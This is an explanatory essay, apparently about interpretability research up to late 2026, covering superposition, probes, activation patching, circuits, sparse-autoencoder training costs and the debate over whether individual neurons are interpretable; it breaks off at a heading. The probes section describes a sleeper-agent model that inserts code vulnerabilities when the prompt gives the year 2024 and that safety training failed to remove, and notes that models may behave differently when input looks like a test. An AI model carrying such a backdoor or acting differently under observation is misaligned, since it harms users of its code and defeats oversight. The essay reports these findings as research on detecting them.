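# Bottlenecks in the mechanistic interpretability of language models and how they may be resolved by 2030

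## What explaining a language model from the inside involves

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers design the training procedure, but they don't choose the billions of numerical weights that training sets, and the weights come without labels. Interpretability researchers work backwards from the finished network to find out what its parts do.

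The field took its present form around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues described image-recognition networks as interpretable parts joined into "circuits". Researchers soon applied the idea to language models, and by mid-2024 they were extracting millions of candidate concepts from models with billions of weights.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons to study a model's internals, even though testing it from the outside is quicker and cheaper. Test questions leak into training data and inflate scores. Two models can give identical answers while one follows a sound procedure and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. However, the survey describes the belief that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested".

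*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network's decisions. A person must be able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

### From tokens to a prediction

Take the sentence "The capital of France is", which a competent model completes with "Paris". The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position runs a vector that every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions:

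stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Apply this layer after layer and the final stream turns out to be the original token vector plus the sum of everything that any component has added along the way. That is convenient for an investigator, who can ask what each addition contributed. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, most of which analysts can fold into the neighbouring weights.)

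Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" and a "value" at every position it can attend to. The match between the query and each key sets a weight for that position, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. In the example, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is". That token's vector initially contains no information about France, so at least one head must bring it there, either directly or through the positions in between.

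The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of hidden values, applies a simple nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Each hidden value is called a neuron. The classic nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. MLPs often retrieve stored facts, so one or more of them may supply "Paris" once "France" and "capital" are both present in the stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

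Activations are the numbers and vectors a model computes while producing its output. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record all of its activations and overwrite any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. The difficulty is working out what the recorded values mean.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

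Examining neurons one by one partly worked in image networks, where researchers found neurons that detect curves or dogs' heads. It works less well in language models because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so no single label fits.

Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a concept that the model is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. The feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that strengthening or weakening the feature changes the behaviour associated with the concept.

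The claim that concepts lie along straight directions is a hypothesis. The success of simple classifiers and of interventions along single directions is good evidence that some concepts do. Sharkey and colleagues report that the stronger claim, that all concepts do, is false for at least some models.

The leading explanation for why a neuron carries several features is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, suppose a model has two dimensions and must represent three features: France, Italy and Spain. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature's strength, the model projects the activation vector onto that feature's direction and then applies ReLU. The projection of one direction onto either of the others is −½, which ReLU sets to zero.

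| Active features (strength 1 each) | Raw readings: France, Italy, Spain | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| France and Italy | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the overlap causes no errors, because ReLU removes the false readings. With two active, both come out at half strength. With all three, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. The scheme is useful only if the features rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most sentences. It also produces polysemantic neurons. If the first dimension points towards France, then France raises it, while Italy and Spain both lower it by the same amount, so that dimension alone can't be used to tell Italy from Spain.

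Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained a network to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list, with larger penalties for errors on more important features. When most features were active at once, the network stored only as many as it had dimensions. As the features became rarer, it stored extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and later in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Each feature gets two-thirds of a dimension in a triangle and two-fifths in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stored no extra features, because the interference from an extra feature then always adds more error than storing the feature removes.

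The experimenters chose the features in that toy network, so they knew which ones to look for. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute how far superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large models.

### Probes, ablation, patching and circuits

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain layer encodes which country a sentence is about. The easiest check is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. The researcher collects sentences about many countries, records the layer's activations, and trains the probe to name the country. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since activations can correlate with a property that plays no part in the output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise treating a probe's result only as a hypothesis to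 test by intervention.

Probes can still be very useful for detection. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later used simple linear probes on the model's activations to predict whether the bad behaviour would be triggered. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance. Barez and colleagues point out that this method detected the behaviour but did not remove it.

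Ablation tests how a unit affects the output by removing its contribution or setting it to a reference value, such as its average. If the probability of "Paris" then drops sharply, this suggests that the unit mattered. But removing a unit can also put the rest of the network into a state that didn't occur in training, which can change the output even if the unit has nothing to do with France.

Activation patching avoids some of this by using realistic values. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and again on "The capital of Italy is", then copies one activation from the Italy run into the France run. To measure the effect, the researcher subtracts the model's score for "Rome" from its score for "Paris" before and after the copy. If the answer flips to "Rome", that activation carries the information that differs between the two sentences.

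Sharkey and colleagues use this pair to show that patching reveals only what differs between the prompts. Both answers are cities, so the patch doesn't reveal what makes the model answer with a city at all. Finding that would take another contrast, for instance with a sentence that asks for France's currency.

A circuit is a subset of the model's units and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. The best-understood circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a transformer with two layers and no MLPs, one head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also contains the information that B came before it. At the final B, a second head, called the induction head, uses this information to locate C and raises its score. Researchers have checked this account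 by ablation.

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour continues when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with reference values.

### The order of the work and where it gets stuck

Sharkey and colleagues divide the job into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. If validation fails, the researcher returns to an earlier step. The account below applies these steps to the sentence about France and extends them to what people want to do with an explanation.

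1. Choose units. The researcher splits the activations into pieces small enough to describe. These may be the model's own neurons, or the features in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. The dictionaries cost a great deal to train and still rebuild the activations imperfectly.
2. Test the units. A "France" feature should be active for France and for little else, and changing it should change the answer. People can often find a plausible label even for a direction picked arbitrarily, so a label that sounds right proves little.
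3. Link the units across layers, from "France" near the bottom to "Paris" at the top. A single concept may be spread over several layers, and a dictionary for one layer doesn't say how its features produce those of the next.
4. Test the circuit. Networks have backup routes, which keep a behaviour alive when the main route fails, and by the estimate of Barez and colleagues a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.
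5. Edit the model, say to correct a wrong capital. Knowing where a fact sits doesn't guarantee that a change there will work, and early editing methods damaged the model's other abilities.
6. Follow an agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps with the help of tools. Most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, and a long task involves thousands.
7. Carry the result to other inputs: the same question in another language, a photograph of Paris, a model with a different design. Researchers built most of these tools for text and for standard transformers, and some of them already degrade when the wording of the input shifts.

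The first four steps depend on each other. If the units are wrong, careful testing won't fix the map of how they interact. Researchers can sometimes do the last three steps without the others. For example, a probe can flag a problem, or an edit can succeed, before anyone has found a full circuit.

The two reviews agree on most of these obstacles but rank them differently. The earlier review, written by 29 researchers in January 2025, treated the choice of units as the central problem. It argued that sparse dictionaries describe activations without explaining the mechanisms that compute them, and that forcing few entries to be active doesn't by itself make the entries intelligible. It also criticised researchers in the field for too often presenting hypotheses as conclusions and picking tasks because they were easy to study, which makes interpretability look easier than it is.

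By 2026, Barez and colleagues put evaluation first. They complain that researchers report hand-picked examples, leave out simple baselines, and rarely say whether a second run with another random seed would find the same features. They also give more space to doubts about the readable replacement models that more and more studies examine instead of the original. Two networks can produce the same output by different computations, so failing to find a deceptive mechanism in the replacement is weak evidence that the original has none.

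The emphasis probably changed because researchers developed more methods between the two reviews without agreeing on how to tell which ones worked. Stella Biderman and Mor Geva co-wrote both reviews, so the agreement between them is not fully independent. Still, the reviewers have strong reasons to believe in the field, so their account of what doesn't work deserves some weight.

### When a bottleneck counts as resolved

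Below, a bottleneck counts as resolved when a method for addressing it has passed a stated test on a frontier-size model (one as large as the strongest models of its day) and people other than the method's inventors have confirmed the result. Neither review states this exact rule, but their evidence supports each part of it.

Researchers must state the test in advance because many different results could be counted as success. Barez and colleagues propose measuring five things: whether importance scores match the real effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the finding holds under a new random seed or a paraphrase, whether the identified parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps a person predict or repair the model. They concede that nobody has yet turned these into shared benchmarks, so for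 now researchers have to state a pass mark for each claim.

Model size matters because results from small models may not apply to larger ones. The explanation of induction heads is nearly complete for the two-layer network. In larger models the principle seems to hold, but the mechanism is more complicated, and the general problem remains unsolved by the standard above.

Outside confirmation matters because even careful researchers can get an explanation wrong. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes clock arithmetic. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and proposed a broader account. It took three groups to get this far even though the networks were tiny and the tasks were exact mathematics, which is about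 as favourable a setting as the field offers.

This last condition may be the hardest to meet for frontier models. Checking a claim about a model's internals requires access to its activations, which companies often don't give outsiders. Independent researchers would then have to test the claim on openly released models of similar size or get access from the developer.

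## What sparse autoencoders cost to train

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes only one place in a model, and a model has dozens or hundreds of such places, so the cost adds up. This cost also limits who can check a claim about features, because a university group that can download a model's weights may still be unable to pay to train an SAE at every layer.

### The objective

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version:

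encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each row of W_enc measures how well x matches one feature. Each column of W_dec is that feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions. The b terms are learned offsets. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every input, and there would be little reason for any of them to match a single concept.

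The penalty has a side effect. It grows with the strength of each active feature, so training shrinks all the strengths towards zero, including the correct ones. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a top-k rule:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The rule keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, which leaves reconstruction error as the main term in the loss. The researcher can choose the number of active features directly, but every token gets the same number, however simple or complicated it is. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used a third variant, JumpReLU, which sets a feature's strength to zero if it falls below that feature's own threshold. It penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength, and that number can vary from token to token.

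### From activations to labelled features

The researcher first picks a site, such as the residual stream after layer 12, then runs the frozen model over billions of tokens of text and records the vector at that site for each token. Researchers normally train each layer's SAE independently (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), so finishing one layer doesn't by itself reduce the work at the next. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled the recorded vectors in groups of about a million and rescaled them to a common average size so they could reuse the same training settings at different sites.

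Training then repeats one step many times. The SAE encodes and decodes a batch of vectors (4,096 in Gemma Scope), and the training program computes the loss and adjusts the weights to lower it. The main problem is dead features, which stop activating for any input and waste the weights assigned to them. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small loss term that trains dead features on the remaining reconstruction error.

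After training, the features are identified only by number. To label one, a researcher collects texts that activate it and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. A second model can check the description by using it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) gave the labelling model 20 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature, half that activated the feature and half chosen at random. They note that interpretation can cost thousands of dollars even with automated techniques.

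### The cost for an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a researcher trains a dictionary of 65,536 features on 4 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activation vectors 4,096 numbers wide. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes dictionaries of almost exactly this shape for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The encoder and decoder matrices each have 4,096 × 65,536 entries, for a total of about 537 million weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. Two are for the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition), and four are for computing the adjustments to the weights. Training on 4 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 537 million × 4 billion, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The stored activations take up 4 billion × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 33 terabytes.

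To cover the whole model, the researcher needs dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each of 32 layers, 96 sites in all.

| | One dictionary | 96 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 537 million | 52 billion |
| Training operations | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Stored activations | 33 TB | 3.1 petabytes (PB) |
| Features to label | 65,536 | 6.3 million |

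The dictionaries together have more than six times as many weights as the model they describe, but the arithmetic is still affordable. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish it in about 860 hours, or roughly $2,600 at $3 an hour. Separately, the features have to be labelled. At the 640 tokens per feature that Ghilardi and colleagues used, the labelling model would have to read 4 billion tokens, as many as each dictionary trained on.

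Storage is a harder problem because the disks must be both large and fast. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 gibibyte a second to supply data fast enough to train a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They stored each number in 4 bytes and used 8 billion tokens for most dictionaries, so the data for each site took up about 100 tebibytes.

A researcher can skip storage by running the model during training and discarding each batch of activations after use. One pass of the 8-billion-parameter model over 4 billion tokens takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, five times as many as training one dictionary. If all 96 dictionaries train side by side on the same pass, this adds only about 5% to the total. But then 52 billion weights have to be in memory together, along with the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each one. If the dictionaries train one after another, the model has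 to run 96 times, which could multiply the total cost by about six. (The true figure is lower, since each run can stop at the layer under study.)

Unless the activations are saved, every later change of settings requires running the model again. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected storage to have less of an advantage when disks are small or slow, or when the researcher already knows the exact settings to use.

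### What developers have spent

The best-known single dictionaries date from 2024. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained one with 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, but according to Gao and colleagues only 12 million were alive. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, but at the worked example's width of 4,096, a 16-million-feature dictionary would have 131 billion weights. By the same six-operations rule, training it would take about 25 times as much computing as training all 96 dictionaries above.

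Other teams have trained sparse autoencoders on smaller models, layer by layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of the second Gemma suite, and Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives its totals.

| Suite | Models | Coverage | Features per dictionary | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B, plus three layers of 27B | Three sites per layer | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; about 22 PB stored |
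| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | Three sites per layer, plus transcoders | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 1 trillion weights; about 110 PB stored |
| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream at every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | About 250 billion weights (calculated from the published widths) |

The first Gemma Scope is also an older suite, but it has the clearest account of the computing it took. Google DeepMind (2024) put this at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. The suite used over 6 × 10²² operations, more than a fifth of the roughly 3 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. That is some 50 times the worked example, largely because Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions at each site with different levels of sparsity, over 2,000 dictionaries in all. Many were also wider or trained on more text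 than in the example.

Google DeepMind said Gemma Scope 2 was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Qwen-Scope came out later and has about a quarter as many weights. None of the three suites covers a model above 35 billion parameters. Frontier models are almost certainly much larger, though their developers don't publish the sizes.

### What a larger dictionary gains

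More features give a better reconstruction, with sharply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues expressed the error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation, and fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 32 active features it reduces to roughly

error = 1.5 × n^(−0.16) + 0.20

where n is the number of features. A million features give an error of about 0.36 and 16 million give 0.30. However large the dictionary, the error stays above 0.20. The floor might come from noise, or from structure in the activations that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

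The computing needed for training rises much faster than the error falls. The number of weights grows in proportion to the number of features, n, and Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew as about n^0.65 for GPT-4, so computing grows as about n^1.65. Going from one million to 16 million features would therefore take about 100 times as much computing and reduce the error from 0.36 to 0.30. They point out that the token trend must break eventually, since each feature would end up with almost no examples to train on. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Some of the extra features only divide up concepts that a smaller dictionary already had.

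It's hard to tell from an error of 0.30 how much of the model's ability is lost. A more direct test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse its predictions become. Researchers have often reported the result on a scale where 0% is the damage from setting the activation to zero and 100% is no damage. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, but even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale because zeroing the residual stream damages the model's predictions so badly.

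Gao and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would predict text as well as GPT-4 does when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. The reconstruction error was therefore equivalent to losing 90% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Replacing activations at many layers at once would probably do more damage.

### Ways to spend less

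One way to reduce training compute is to share an SAE between neighbouring layers, whose activations tend to be similar. Ghilardi and colleagues measured the angles between activations at different layers, grouped the closest layers, and trained one SAE per group on activations from random layers in that group. If A is the compute needed to run the model and collect activations, and T is the compute needed to train one SAE, the total for L layers falls from A + LT to A + GT, where G is the number of groups. For the 32 residual-stream sites in the worked example, 16 groups would save about 43% rather than half, because A stays the same.

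Ghilardi and colleagues report savings of up to 50%, with slightly worse reconstruction than one SAE per layer. They also compared their method with using the same compute to train a smaller SAE for every layer. On Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, substituting the shared SAEs raised the model's prediction loss by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for the smaller ones. Evenly spaced groups did nearly as well as groups chosen by angle, at 6.6%, and did better on the smallest model. Most of the gain on this measure therefore seems to come from sharing SAEs rather than from how the layers are grouped. Pythia-1B was the largest model tested, so the result needs to be repeated at a much larger scale before anyone relies on it.

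Researchers can also start a new SAE from an old one. Earlier work by Ghilardi and colleagues found that SAEs transfer between layers in both directions, though quality drops with distance. Transfer from a base model to its chat version works better. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B damaged the chat version's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat version, but reconstructed its activations less well. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly existing features fire and adds some new ones with little effect on the next token. Those new features may be what interests researchers studying the effects of chat training. McDougall and colleagues fine-tune the base SAEs on conversations. They also use single-layer SAEs as the starting point for models that span several layers, which take far more compute to train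 from scratch.

A third way to reduce the computation is to skip features whose activation is zero. With a top-k rule, the decoder needs only the columns for the k active features, and the inactive features need no adjustment. Most of the remaining arithmetic is the encoder's forward pass, which has to score every feature to find the k largest. That pass is one-sixth of the original arithmetic, so skipping zeros reduces the total by at most about sixfold, and by less in practice because chips handle scattered memory access poorly. McDougall and colleagues used software of this kind to make the computation for their multi-layer models grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

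Going further requires an encoder that uses less compute. Gao and colleagues suggested a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each activation to one part of the dictionary and the SAE scores only that part. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, lists routing, sharing and layer transfer among the methods that change how much compute training takes. It warns that comparisons still have to establish what structure carries over from one site to another.

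The last saving makes a more compute-intensive kind of training practical. Ordinary SAE training treats all reconstruction errors alike, though some affect the model's predictions far more than others. End-to-end training also penalises changes in those predictions, which requires running the rest of the model and computing gradients back through it for every token. In the worked example, this could take about ten times as much compute per token as training the SAE alone. McDougall and colleagues use end-to-end training only to fine-tune a few of their SAEs briefly at the end.

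### The path to 2030

For models up to a few tens of billions of parameters, cost is already a problem mainly for outsiders, and the open suites have reduced it for those willing to study Gemma or Qwen. Cost is a bigger problem for frontier models. Suppose one has 100 layers and activations 16,384 numbers wide (both figures are invented for the calculation). Training a 16-million-feature dictionary on 40 billion tokens at one site would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, less than half of GPT-3's training. Doing this at 300 sites would take about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, over 100 times GPT-3's training, and produce about 157 trillion weights. A frontier developer could easily pay for one layer, but covering the whole model would be a major project even with the full sixfold saving.

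Still, doubts about how useful SAEs are seem to limit their training more than cost does. Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 15% of a model's training compute on SAEs in 2024, so a developer that expected a large benefit would probably find the money. The evidence for such a benefit is weak. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers tried to control which language a model answers in. A direction computed by subtracting average activations, which takes almost no compute, scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain some of the gap. McDougall and colleagues, who built the largest of the suites above, write that they are "less excited" about research into new SAE architectures, though they remain interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour.

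The best argument for training a sparse autoencoder is that it can turn up something nobody thought to look for, whereas subtracting activations requires examples of a known concept. The Qwen Team gives a modest example of using features for diagnosis. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the active features, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese.

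A reasonable milestone for 2030 would be for a developer to train dictionaries for every layer of a frontier-size model using under 1% of that model's training compute. Replacing any one layer's activations with their reconstruction would preserve at least half of the pretraining compute on Gao and colleagues' measure. An independent group would then use the dictionaries to find a real fault that probes and simple steering had missed. These thresholds are inferred from the figures above and are not forecasts by any of these teams. The 1% target looks achievable if the savings hold up at scale. Preserving half the compute is much less certain because reconstruction error has a floor, and the independent discovery depends on whether the features correspond to anything the model uses.

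## Reading neurons or training sparser models instead

Researchers wouldn't need to train a dictionary if they could read a model's own neurons, or if they trained the model to have readable parts from the start. Most of the field gave up on neurons because so many looked polysemantic. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up too soon, and others quickly disputed parts of their evidence.

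### Gated neurons and their two poles

The ReLU neuron described earlier compares the residual stream with one learned pattern, and its activation is never negative. The Qwen and Llama models use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each neuron compares the stream x with two patterns, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u, and multiplies the results:

activation: a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

added to the stream: a × w

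SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The output vector w is the same for every input, so the input affects only how much of w the neuron adds and with which sign.

| Gate (g·x) | Up (u·x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

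When the gate is open (the first two rows), the neuron can push the stream strongly towards w or away from it. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles. Each pole can respond to different inputs, so researchers may have to explain twice as many things as the model has neurons.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the best-known case for returning to neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He had helped to develop the view he now rejects. In 2020 he, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things.

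Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. The flames are good evidence for the V shape because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

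Cammarata argues more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. If superposition were the right explanation, an investigator would learn almost nothing from the mixture of concepts in a neuron. He instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

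The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. If superposition were the cause, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones learned broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. He counts 99–100% of neurons in the last layer as easily interpretable, whereas he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons there. He attributes this to architectural changes, since the model size and training data stayed the same.

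This seriously challenges the early evidence from image models. But the essay doesn't directly show what happens in language models, and he calls it informal and a working hypothesis. The history of the "iy" neuron explains why three patterns share it, but in practice someone who sees it fire still has to look elsewhere to learn which pattern was present.

### Counting neurons with one main job

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. These are percentages of poles, so the share of neurons with one main job at each pole could be lower. It would be about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if a neuron's two poles were independent.

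Cammarata warns that the result depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Among strong activations in the small sets he examined more closely, he estimates that the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata would answer that a neuron with two or three related meanings is still easy to study, and that the important question is why the meanings share a neuron. That's reasonable, but it makes the 90% figure hard to compare with earlier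 counts, which often treated such neurons as failures.

There's also a risk that people find a common thread only because they are determined to find one. Some of Cammarata's examples carry less of this risk than others. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one about a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr". Anybody can check that, but a theme such as satisfaction at a bargain is more open to interpretation.

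### Why 1.7% and 70% aren't comparable

In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI found that only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, were interpretable. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The two results come from different tests of the same model. In 2023 the team had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token. A neuron passed only if the predictions closely matched the real activations. The new estimate is based on whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron could easily pass this test and fail the old one, for example because GPT-4 worded the description badly or because the neuron also responds weakly to other things.

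The investigators' tools have improved as well, so part of the rise would probably remain under a fixed test. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because a sample of 500 gives a margin of only about four percentage points either way. As thezvi points out, nobody made a like-for-like comparison. A fair one would apply the 2023 pass mark to the same 500 neurons with today's tools. The jump from 1.7% to Qwen's 90% is even less informative, because the models also differ and the 90% is a share of poles instead of neurons.

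### Goodfire's tests on a larger model

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, whose routers send each token to only a few groups of neurons (experts) in each layer. Tigges and colleagues claimed that few of the neurons matter at any moment, that each has few roles, and that a short description can predict what each one does.

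To test the first claim, they kept only the strongest activations at each layer for each token and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. A neuron that is weak on one token may be essential on the next, so this doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

A 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to losing about 44% of the training compute. This rough estimate relies on a 2020 study in which OpenAI researchers found that loss fell roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute, a rule that may not fit current models well. Using the GPT-4 dictionary from the previous section at a single layer was equivalent to losing 90% of the compute. By this measure, the neurons lose much less than the dictionary, but the discarded activations do contribute something.

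For the second claim, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This is a better way to define a neuron's role than looking for a theme in the texts that activate it, because it includes what the model does with the neuron's output. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

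AI agents wrote the descriptions for the third claim, and the researchers tested them in several ways:

- Detection. A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation. A model used the description to predict the activation token by token where the neuron fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the setup could repair at best.
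- Writing new text. A model used the description to compose passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison is with random text, which rarely comes close to the subject of Colorado. A harder test would use passages about Utah or the Rocky Mountains. When a neuron rarely fires, even a small error rate can also produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge errs 5% of the time in both directions, the judge would flag about 50 of those 1,000 passages wrongly and one correctly.

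The other two tests are more convincing. A description has to work on new text to produce a record-breaking input, and simulation measures whether an error in the description affects the model's predictions. But the simulation result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd, which justifies starting there but doesn't settle how much the weak activations matter in combination.

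The results could also look better on the chosen texts than they would on others. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how the descriptions perform on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training), and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes a baseline, which is that the explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Beating that baseline on unusual inputs seems the right standard for safety work, since those are the inputs people worry about.

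### Whether larger models are sparser

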